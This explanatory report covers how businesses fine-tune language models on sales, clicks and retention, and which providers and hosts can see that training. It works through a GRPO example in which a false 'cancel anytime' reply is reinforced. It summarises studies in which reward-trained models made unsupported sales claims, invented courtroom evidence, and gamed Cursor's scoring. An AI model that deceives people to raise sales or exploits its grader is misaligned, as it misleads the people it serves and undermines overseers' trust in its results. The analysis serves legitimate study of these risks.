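# Provider responsibility when customers fine-tune AI models for sales, clicks and retention

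## Fine-tuning services and the parties involved

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model after its main training. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. Businesses use it to adapt a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to their own work, and cloud companies sell it as a service. A shop can fine-tune a model to talk to visitors on its website and base the training on whether those visitors then buy, click, sign up or come back next month. A measured business outcome used as a training target in this way is a conversion metric.

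A fine-tuned model can involve up to four parties. The provider develops the original model and offers businesses the model itself or training on it. The host is a cloud or training company that fine-tunes and runs models that others developed. The customer is the business that fine-tunes and deploys the model, and the end user is the person who chats with it. If a mattress shop fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on Amazon's cloud, Alibaba is the provider, Amazon is the host, the shop is the customer, and a person asking about mattress returns is the end user. If the shop instead fine-tunes one of Amazon's own Nova models, Amazon is both provider and host.

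### Prompts and the three kinds of fine-tuning

The shop could also write instructions instead of changing the weights. A system prompt is a block of text that a business places before every conversation ("You work for a mattress shop. Mention our pillows."), and the model processes it afresh each time. Deleting the line about pillows removes the behaviour. Anyone who has the prompt can read what the business asked for. Fine-tuning leaves no such text. It changes the weights, so the effect carries over from one conversation to the next and is visible only in what the model does. Microsoft (2026) advises businesses to get the best results they can from prompts before training a model. For those that only want a certain tone or format, it recommends prompts, fixed output formats or supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement fine-tuning.

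Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example conversations that end with the desired answer. Each row of the training file holds one conversation. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the capital of France and the assistant answers "Paris". Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer. The model learns whatever the examples contain, so one trained on transcripts of a shop's best salespeople may pick up their exaggerations along with their product knowledge.

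In preference fine-tuning, the training file gives two answers to each prompt and marks the better one. Nobody has to write an ideal answer or explain why one answer is better. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. According to Windows Report's *Azure AI just made GPT-4.1 fine-tuning faster and more accessible*, DPO is simpler than older methods because it needs no reward model, a separate model that predicts people's ratings.

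For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is code or a model that turns an answer into a numerical reward. The model being trained produces several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* says the model must already succeed some of the time, because training has no signal to follow if every answer gets the lowest possible score or every answer gets the highest. The grader must also score answers without a person's help. OpenAI also wants tasks with verifiable answers, and tells customers to rewrite any task on which two careful people would often disagree.

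Sales work doesn't fit these conditions well. Purchases are easy to count, but no single reply to a shopper is verifiably correct, and the shopper is absent during training, so the business needs to use past outcomes or a simulated shopper. OpenAI's list of uses, which ranges from semiconductor design to medical codes and tax analysis, includes no sales work. *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes chatbot interactions among the subjective tasks that customers can train for with an AI model as judge. The method can be applied to any subject because a grader only has to return a number, which can be a revenue forecast. OpenAI warns customers about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to high scores without real skill. In a sales chat, a model could do this by making a false statement that closes the sale.

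### Who sees what

Whether a party could notice that a model has begun to mislead people depends on what that party can access. The table below covers the common arrangement in which the customer trains and runs the model on the host's machines and the provider is a separate company. It shows only what each party can technically access, since a contract may forbid a host from looking at what passes through its servers.

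| | Provider (not hosting) | Host | Customer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing | Stores or processes it | Everything | Nothing, even where it includes the user's own chats |
| Grader | Nothing | Varies by service | Everything | Nothing |
| Trained model | Nothing | Stores it and could test it | Can test it, and on some services download it | Only its messages |
| Live conversations | Nothing | Processes them while it runs the model | All of them, if it keeps logs | Their own |
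| Complaints | Few | Few | Most | Their own |

The customer is by far the best informed party. The shop chose the data and the target, and it handles the returns, so it can connect a promise in a chat with a refund request three weeks later. It also profits as long as nobody makes that connection. If the model tells an end user that a mattress will cure a bad back, the user can't tell that sales figures shaped the reply. Users will probably complain to the shop, if they complain at all, because its name is on the website. If the model makes the same false promise to several hundred shoppers, each sees only their own conversation, where the promise looks like an isolated mistake.

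Hosts differ most in how they handle the grader. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI models, a customer can write the grader into the job request itself. Microsoft's sample request compares the model's output with a stored reference answer, a rule that anyone with access to the request can read. Foundry also accepts graders at a network address, in which case the scoring logic can stay on the customer's side. On Bedrock, AWS's service for running and customising models, the customer either writes Python code that runs on Amazon's machines or gives written grading instructions to a judge model, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* describes. Either way, the grader runs inside the host's systems. *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains that customers of Tinker, the training service of the American company Thinking Machines, keep the data, the training code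 and the rewards. They call four functions on Tinker's servers, which generate text, compute how the weights should change, update the weights and save the result. Thinking Machines has to process the text to train on it, but need not receive the code that scores it.

Whether a host has the grader's code matters when the customer trains on a conversion metric, because the grader is the clearest record of what the business wanted. A host that has code rewarding completed purchases can at least find out that it is training a model to sell, while a host that receives only text and numbers would have to infer this from the conversations.

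The table's distinction between live conversations and training data is less clear on Bedrock, where customers can train directly on stored invocation logs, the records of earlier exchanges with a model, without assembling a separate dataset. A shop can use last month's chats with shoppers as training prompts, all on Amazon's servers. AWS promises to keep training data and custom models private and not to use them to improve its public models, and Thinking Machines promises never to train on customer content. These promises protect the customer's secrets from reuse, but they do not settle whether a host may, or must, read the material to look for harm to end users.

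### The services on offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one. From 2 July 2026, neither could organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers lose the ability to create new jobs on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already trained keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. For many, that will be 14 January 2027, when GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down along with every fine-tuned version of them. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its retirement date. OpenAI recommends that the others move to GPT-6 Luna, which they will have to steer with prompts because self-serve training will have ended by then.

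Customers had few models to choose from on OpenAI's fine-tuning platform even before the wind-down. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer noted that supervised fine-tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 variants, and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The same customer asked whether the money and computing already spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted, and much of it will be if a business stays with OpenAI.

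Amazon, by contrast, has expanded its fine-tuning services. It launched reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock on 3 December 2025 for one of its own models, Nova 2 Lite. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced support for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and train without the developer's involvement. In August 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only those three models. SageMaker AI, Amazon's general machine-learning service, offers a wider selection. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning for a dozen more open-weight models in March 2026, including gpt-oss-120b,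 several sizes of Qwen, smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Customers do not have to set up or manage any servers.

Microsoft is the main exception to the drift towards open weights, because Foundry still trains OpenAI's closed models. It offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini from 13 regions in April 2026, and the following month Microsoft listed the same method for GPT-5 at "gated" general availability, so not every customer has access by default. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026), extended training on those two older models for current customers, "only on Microsoft Foundry", and reported existing demand of hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Microsoft has also added open-weight models to Foundry in public preview,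 including Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B from the French company Mistral, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B.

Tinker shows how many open-weight models customers can now fine-tune. It started in October 2025 with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. By mid-November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed the company's own Inkling models alongside Nvidia's Nemotron, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, several Qwen models, both gpt-oss models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company had removed all Llama models in June. Training costs between about $0.40 and $32 per million tokens, depending on the model, so a small business can afford a modest experiment. The uses the company discloses are financial judgment, hardware design, search, coding, audio analysis and prediction. Like OpenAI's list, they don't include selling. A rival, Together AI, describes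 a similar service in *Together Post-Training*. Customers write the training loop, Together runs the hardware, and the customer owns the resulting Qwen, GLM or Kimi model.

These lists show what customers can train but give little information about how many do so or for what purpose. A business cannot start fine-tuning today on OpenAI's self-serve platform, but at least four other companies will train an open-weight model for it.

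### When the provider is two companies, or absent

On its own platform, OpenAI developed the model, received the training file, ran the job, stored the result and served every conversation. It could refuse the job, test the model before release or withdraw it afterwards. For GPT-5 on Foundry, two companies divide those powers. OpenAI developed the model, and Microsoft operates the service on which the customer trains it. If a shopper asks what "the provider" should have done, the question concerns both companies, and the answer depends partly on terms between them that the shopper will never see.

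If a model's weights are open, customers can fine-tune it without involving the developer. For example, in the year OpenAI wound down fine-tuning on its own platform, customers could train its gpt-oss models on Bedrock, SageMaker AI, Foundry and Tinker without OpenAI doing anything or even knowing about it. A customer with enough hardware can also download the weights and train them on its own machines, in which case no outside company sees anything listed in the table above.

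Thinking Machines is both provider and host, and controls every copy of a model, until it releases the weights and becomes one host among others. When it introduced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026, it offered fine-tuning on Tinker while the weights were still closed. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that customers would be able to download their trained versions once the company had completed external safety tests and published the weights, which it planned to do the following week. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls release irreversible and treats hosted fine-tuning and monitored access as possible earlier stages. Before releasing the first Inkling, the company also ran a fine-tuning study to find out the worst that others could train the model to do. Such a study takes place at the last point when a developer can still withhold the weights.

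Even the developer's contribution can be hard to isolate. Thinking Machines used data generated by other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A behavior in the mattress shop's chatbot might come from the shop's fine-tuning, from Inkling, or from a model whose output was used to train Inkling.

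Knowledge, technical skill and control over the model used to sit largely with one company, but in the market of late 2026 they are spread over several. A mattress shop that fine-tunes a model may have no idea that rewarding sales can teach it to lie, and no staff who could test for it. The companies with that expertise may never learn what the shop was rewarding. Holding the shop responsible for everything is a reasonable starting point, since it picked the target and took the money, but that does not settle what each party owes the end user when the training target is a conversion metric.

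## How sales, clicks and retention become a training signal

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs a score for every reply the model writes during training, so a company that wants to train on sales must first turn its sales records into a way of scoring replies. For example, a company that sells broadband through a chatbot can log its chats with shoppers and match each chat to what happened next, such as an order, a click on the checkout link or a return visit. It uses these records to build a grader that gives high scores to the kind of reply that tended to come before an order. The training service then gives the model questions from the logs. The model writes several replies to each question, the grader scores them, and the service adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

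OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* sums up the service's part of this loop as "sample, grade, update", and AWS describes the same cycle for Bedrock. The customer logs the chats and builds the grader, and those steps determine what the model learns.

The logs are missing many outcomes. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a sales model called Javo, whose makers collected 4.6 million commercial conversations but could match only 17.4% of them to an outcome. A shopper who chats on a phone and orders from a laptop the next day can easily look like someone who never bought.

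### Why a live sale cannot score four replies

When a model writes four replies to a shopper's question, the shopper sees only one and then buys or doesn't. The seller can't know what the same shopper would have done after reading the other three. The seller could show the four replies to four different people, but a purchase might only mean that the buyer had already decided to buy. A standard statistical test needs roughly 1,050 shoppers per reply to tell a reply that sells to 5% of shoppers from one that sells to 8%. That number covers only one question, and the model changes with every round of training.

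Graders also have to return a score quickly. OpenAI's *Graders* sets a two-minute limit on running a customer's scoring code. AWS allows up to 15 minutes but recommends seconds. A household may take a week to choose a broadband supplier, so a grader can't wait for that decision before scoring.

A company with enough traffic can train on live reactions by scoring one reply per person and averaging over a huge number of people. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its autocomplete model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, -0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions to it. *Improving Composer through real-time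 RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the signal for Cursor's larger coding model is noisy even with fresh data, and that training needs large batches to show progress. A broadband seller with a few thousand chats a day, most of which end without an order, has far less data to train on.

Most businesses therefore need a substitute for the live sale. One option is a predictor, a model trained on the logs to estimate the chance of a purchase from the text of a chat. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such classifiers in *Sell More, Play Less* to judge a shopper's intention to buy at the end of a conversation, but used them to test sales models, not to train them. A predictor works in moments and can score sentences no shopper has read. Its scores reflect what happened in the old chats, so if the salespeople who played down the minimum contract term closed more deals, similar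 wording will score well.

The seller can also have a second language model play the shopper. Su and colleagues trained one on more than 8,000 sales conversations, partly because general-purpose models kept swapping roles. GPT-4o did so in 17.44% of cases, and the specially trained model in 8.8%. Tannenbaum notes that sales models' English scores on this benchmark under two different simulators had a correlation of only 0.24, so a model that has learned to win over one simulated shopper may do little for another. A 2026 comparison of simulated users with real purchase outcomes is titled *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, which is another way they can mislead a seller. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on simulated audiences for sales, elections and social media, and found that harmful behaviour rose along with performance. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly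 accessible*, OpenAI's platform trains only single replies, so a simulated shopper could react to an answer but not hold a conversation.

A seller can fine-tune a model on only the past chats that ended well, which requires no grader during training. Javo's makers used a more careful version of this method with Qwen3-32B. They first trained it on sellers' replies from the logs. Then they assembled 190,000 pairs of replies given at similar points in a conversation. The preferred reply in each pair came before progress, such as a booking, and the other came before the shopper stalled or left. This matching helps, but a reply that came before a booking did not necessarily cause it.

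Javo does appear to increase sales. Tannenbaum, who works for the company behind Javo, randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to a leading general-purpose model with the same tools and instructions, or to no agent (20 of the sites also had a group for human sales staff). Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% over no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, it converted 21.6% more than the general-purpose model. Javo's training also included 34,000 examples that taught it not to make claims absent from the catalogue, and the study counted unsupported claims and complaints separately from sales, since revenue alone would not have revealed either.

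### The group-relative update

When the service has scores for several replies to one question, it must decide how hard to push each reply up or down. Bedrock uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The reward is the grader's score. The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread around their mean. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

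Suppose the broadband company's contract has a 12-month minimum term and a fee for leaving early. A shopper asks, "Can I cancel at any time?" The model writes four replies, and only the last is false. A predictor trained on old chats estimates the share of shoppers who would buy after each reply.

| Reply | Predicted purchase rate | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, there is a 12-month minimum term and a fee for leaving early. | 0.04 | -0.015 | -1.00 |
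| You can cancel free of charge once the first 12 months are over. | 0.05 | -0.005 | -0.33 |
| The contract runs for 12 months, and after that you're free to leave. | 0.05 | -0.005 | -0.33 |
| Yes, you can cancel whenever you like at no cost. | 0.08 | +0.025 | +1.67 |

The mean is 0.055. The squared differences from it average 0.000225, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.015. Dividing each difference by 0.015 gives the advantages. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which would make the last advantage +1.44 and leave the order unchanged.)

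The fourth reply, which is false, sells to three more shoppers in a hundred than the next best reply, and it is the only one of the four that training makes more likely. Training most strongly discourages the reply that mentions both the minimum term and the fee. The grader forecasts purchases from the text alone, without access to the contract. If the company let everyone leave for free, the fourth reply would become true, but it would still score 0.08 and have the same advantage of +1.67.

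A grader that only forecasts purchases scores replies by how likely they are to sell, whether they are true or false. A false reply that puts shoppers off scores below the mean, so training makes it rarer. But when the honest answer is unwelcome, a false answer can sell more than any true one. A grader could be built to subtract points for false claims as well.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the commercial gain from the calculation. If all four purchase rates were a hundred times smaller, the lie would bring in three extra sales per ten thousand shoppers instead of three per hundred, but its advantage would still be +1.67. The same rescaling can make small errors in the predictor strongly affect training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies the division as a source of bias because it gives some questions more weight than others. *What Broke & Why*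 (2026) describes a fix, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The four advantages would then be the differences in the table's third column. The lie would have less influence relative to questions whose scores vary more widely, but training would still favour it over the three true replies.

The full GRPO formula, set out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), has two built-in limits. It caps how much a single update can gain from changing a reply's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Neither limit depends on whether a reply is true, but both can slow the model's move towards the lie, and the penalty may stop it partway if the original model rarely made such claims.

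The push toward the lie also fades once the lie dominates the replies. If all four replies promise free cancellation and all four score 0.08, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. According to the same paper, this holds however many of the answers were wrong. An honest reply in a later group would score below the mean, and training would again make it less likely.

### Click training at Meta

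Meta used clicks to train AdLlama, a model that suggests variations on an advertiser's ad text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, regard purchases as the real goal, but used clicks because purchases were too rare and too noisy to train on.

Meta had an unusually good source of comparisons because its advertisers had long been testing several human-written texts for the same advertisement, with the same picture and target audience. The researchers took pairs of these texts, each with at least 2,000 views, and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. They trained a reward model on about seven million pairs, and it then picked the better text in new pairs around 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

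They used this reward model to train a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares a reply's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. The model tended to write longer and longer text, so they added a penalty for length. After a certain point in training, the scores kept rising but the text became repetitive or irrelevant, so they used a second reward model and a small round of human ratings to choose a suitable version from the training run.

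For ten weeks from 16 February 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. The test covered 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, since the reported standard error implies a 95% range for the increase from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations.

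A predictor only slightly better than chance was enough to change what a model wrote and how people responded. The analysis covered clicks, views and the number of advertisements, none of which shows whether the text was true. With AdLlama, however, an advertiser who presumably knew the offer had to select each text before anyone else saw it. A sales chatbot like the broadband company's lacks this safeguard because it answers the shopper directly.

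### Retention at Chai Research

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted more new users to be active on the thirtieth day after their first chat. They could not use that figure to label individual replies because it takes a month to collect and is measured per user, not per message. Instead, they used two faster signals from the logs: whether the user kept writing after a reply, and whether the user pressed a button to ask for a different one.

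Chai trained a small reward model to predict these signals. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. This early system scored replies as reinforcement fine-tuning does, but it never used the scores to update the chatbot's weights, although the paper lists training with PPO as a later step. A provider that tested only those weights would therefore have found no trace of the retention target.

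The researchers compared three reward models with the plain chatbot over 30 days, using groups of new users.

| Signal the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. A business that trains on a quick proxy for a metric that takes longer to measure may improve the proxy a lot and the metric itself very little. Chai's numbers don't show whether people came back because they enjoyed the app or because they had trouble staying away.

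### What each target leaves out

| Target | Delay | Noise | Harms it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Seconds | Lowest, because clicks are common | Anything that happens after the click |
| Sales | Minutes to months | High, because most shoppers don't buy | Later regret and hidden terms, as well as harm to people who were misled but didn't buy |
| Retention | Weeks by definition | High, because prices and rivals also affect it | Dependence, and people who stay because leaving is hard |

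Even clicks are a noisy measure of a single text. With 2,000 views and a click rate of 3.1%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.4 percentage points, twice the average gain that AdLlama achieved. Sales of expensive goods accumulate even more slowly. *SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day test in two Chinese provinces of a system that used completed sales to rank potential buyers for human salespeople. Over the whole test, each salesperson who used the system converted only 1.6 to 2.7 more leads than colleagues without it. A conversion metric puts honesty at risk when it shapes what a model says, but this system only decided whom to call, so it had no opportunity to lie.

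A seller can make the sales target less crude by waiting to see which sales are reversed. Tannenbaum's main measure subtracts refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the end of the trial, which would exclude the sale of a sofa returned because it is the wrong colour. It would probably still count the sale to the broadband subscriber, who may not try to leave until month seven.

Training for retention may discourage deception quite well when customers can leave at any time, as with a meal kit, because people tend to abandon a company that has deceived them. It fails to do so for the broadband company, because subscribers who believed the false reply are still paying on day 30, bound by the contract term they were told did not exist. The logs therefore record the false reply as a success.

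### Whether providers' advice rules out a conversion metric

OpenAI advises customers to choose tasks with verifiable answers. If the broadband company followed this advice, it would naturally use a different grader, one that checks replies against the contract. Two careful people who read the contract would agree on the answer to "Can I cancel at any time?", but they would have much more trouble agreeing on which reply sells best.

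But this is advice about what works, and OpenAI's guide also says that a grader can encode "accuracy, style, safety, or any metric". The guide recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail mark, which suits a purchase forecast, because a predicted rate of 0.05 or 0.08 is smoother than a record of whether each customer bought.

The technical limits don't prevent customers from training a model on predicted sales either. OpenAI's Python graders have no network access, so they can't look up orders in the seller's system, and their code must stay under 256 kB. But they come with scikit-learn, a standard library for building small predictive models, and a simple purchase predictor based on word counts could fit within that limit. The customer could also instruct one of OpenAI's models to rate from 0 to 1 how likely a reply is to close the sale. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists the same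 restrictions on code, but they don't apply to the outside graders that Foundry accepts in preview, so a predictor there can be any size.

Amazon's documentation comes closer to inviting such training. AWS lists tasks whose success a program can verify through "performance metrics" among the suitable uses, and promises a model "optimized for the metric that matters to you". *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* allows the customer's reward code to call external services, and *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* allows the same for Qwen and gpt-oss. Both pages recommend checking task completion, format, safety and length, but neither lists truth. The Nova page does offer a ready-made template for judging whether an answer is faithful to a source document. The broadband company could use that template with its contract, but nothing requires it to.

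AWS tells customers to worry if rewards level off below 0.15. The predicted purchase rates in the broadband example are all well below that, so they would trigger the warning, but for the wrong reason. Multiplying every score by ten would remove the warning without changing the advantages.

Amazon shares OpenAI's concern about reward hacking and wants scores to be "non-exploitable". OpenAI suggests looking for it by comparing the grader's scores with human experts' judgments. Cursor's coding model learned to exploit its scoring in two ways. It issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company was discarding those cases instead of counting them as failures. It also asked questions instead of making risky edits, since code it never wrote could not lower its score. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that exploits are less likely to succeed in live training, because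 real users notice bad work.

In sales, that protection works only against lies that don't increase sales. If the predictor is wrong and a false promise of free cancellation doesn't sell more broadband, a live test would show disappointing sales and give the company a reason to fix its grader. If the predictor is right, the live test confirms that the new model sells more. The model hasn't exploited a flaw in the grader, and the sales figures give the company no reason to check what the model tells people. OpenAI's comparison with human experts could still expose the lie, provided that the company asks those experts whether the replies are true, not whether they are good at selling.

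## What training for conversion does to honesty

The broadband example shows that a grader forecasting only sales will reward a lie that sells. Its purchase rates were invented, so it doesn't show how often a model would produce such a lie, or whether an honest pitch would usually win anyway. Several research groups have trained language models to win sales, arguments or approval, and compared their false or harmful replies before and after training. In a sales experiment, training added at most about a dozen misleading pitches per thousand. In a persuasion experiment set in a courtroom, it raised the number of invented facts from about one per trial to more than six. A study of customer-service agents found no measurable increase in lying.

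### Pitches written for simulated shoppers

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* is the experiment closest to a shop fine-tuning a model on sales. The two Stanford researchers took product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each product, the model wrote two one-paragraph pitches, with instructions to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

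OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 shoppers, each with a short biography. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up British actor. Each shopper read both pitches, wrote down some thoughts and chose one product to buy. The shoppers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell when a pitch added something to the original description.

El and Zou used these reactions to train the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it on the pitch that most shoppers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand, and discarded the other pitch. Their own method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the thoughts of all 20 shoppers. Those thoughts can show which part of a pitch worked, which a choice between two pitches can't. Each training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, so a small business could do the same.

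To measure honesty, the researchers gave GPT-4o each test pitch with the product description and had it flag misrepresentation. The last column shows how often shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over one the same model wrote before training.

| Model and training method | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Choices won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.91% | 1.43% | 50.1% |
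| Qwen, text feedback | 0.91% | 1.27% | 50.5% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.28% | 2.41% | 56.3% |
| Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | 55.9% |

The largest relative increase, 57% for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, amounts to about five more misleading pitches per thousand. For a large retailer whose chatbot talked to 100,000 people a month, that would still mean about 520 more misled shoppers each month.

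But chance could explain much of the change, because so few pitches were flagged. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, Llama's rate was 2.54% both before training and after text feedback. The increase in the average from 2.28% to 2.60% comes entirely from the other run, in which the rate rose from 1.76% to 2.73%.

The researchers repeated the training with a different audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. Misrepresentation again rose in all four cases. For Llama with text feedback, it rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and this time the trained model scored higher in every run. This is the paper's best evidence that training for sales can make pitches less honest. The other three increases were small. Untrained Qwen's pitches should not depend on who will later read them, but it scored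 0.91% in one set of tests and 1.17% in the other. That gap is larger than three of the eight increases.

The AI judge is another source of doubt. El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether each pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" conduct that is probably unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. They did not ask it to check each claim against the description, so it could easily miss a small unsupported detail. People who labelled 20 of the sales pitches agreed with GPT-4o on 18, but 20 pitches are too few to measure its accuracy on something this rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors alone would account for every flag on untrained Qwen.

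One of the paper's examples is a protective case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch. Before training, the model's pitch made no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it included "soft and flexible silicone". The case may well have been silicone, as many are, but the product description never mentions it, so the model had no basis for the claim. A shopper would have no reason to doubt such an ordinary detail, and a shop should expect this kind of training to produce unsupported claims like this one more often than brazen lies.

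### What the 6.3% sales gain measures

The abstract of El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, which the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference lists unchanged, pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The paper's tables show that these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced Llama's 6.3% sales gain and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise and a 5.9% sales gain. The abstract's election figures come from two different models, with the 4.9% gain in vote share from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen.

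The 6.3% increase in "sales" also doesn't show how many more products a shop would sell, because each simulated shopper had to buy one of two products. Two equally good pitches would each win half the time. Llama won 56.3% of these contests, which is 6.3 percentage points above 50%.

Misrepresentation rose most for Qwen, whose pitches sold hardly any better after training, and least for Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which had the largest sales gain. These results don't show that the models had to be dishonest to sell more. The models may have learned a more promotional style that included more unsupported claims. If so, a business that trains a model this way might end up with a less honest model and no more revenue.

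El and Zou tested whether real people share the simulated shoppers' taste. They showed paid participants 49 pairs of pitches, written by Llama before and after text feedback, and asked which one would make them more likely to buy, though nobody spent any money. The 38 participants who passed attention checks preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in simulation. This is a good answer to the objection that simulated shoppers' preferences are nothing like people's. But the test can't show whether people reward false claims, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained any.

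Harmful output also mostly increased in the election and social media tasks. The two exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where the share containing numbers absent from the original news article fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback. Qwen's share rose from 1.66% to 3.97% and 4.79%, respectively. With the demographic audience, 7 of the 20 measurements across all tasks fell, though none of the sales ones did. Training on the same reward can therefore make one model invent more numbers and another fewer, so a provider can't predict the result for one model from tests on another.

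El and Zou also trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted the sales job but rejected one on elections. After rejection fine-tuning, the model's pitches won 58.1% of choices, more than either open-weight model's did with the same audience. The paper reports no misrepresentation rates for GPT-4o mini, so its only test on a closed model doesn't show whether the training affected honesty.

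### Invented evidence in the courtroom

Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect in an experiment by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey, all heard between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, which makes an invented fact much easier to identify than in a sales pitch. The model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant was guilty. After each turn, the juror reported a probability of guilt. The reward was:

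reward = final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × format score

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps with GRPO, the method that Bedrock uses. The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest, but no part of the reward depended on honesty. The format score only checked whether the answer had the right layout.

The untrained 4B model raised a stubborn juror's estimate of the probability of guilt, which began at 10%, by an average of 49 percentage points. After training, it raised the estimate by 86 points, to near certainty. Fabricated claims also rose from about one per trial to more than six, counting only concrete inventions, such as a person, object, document, date or number that appears nowhere in the evidence. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model invented a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub,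 although the theft took place decades before such a video could have existed.

Training against the stubborn juror seems to have made false information more common. It appeared in 73% of the 4B model's trials when the model trained against a neutral juror, who began at 50%, and in nearly all of them when it trained against the stubborn one. A sales team may run the same risk if it trains its model mainly on reluctant shoppers because those are the sales it wants to win.

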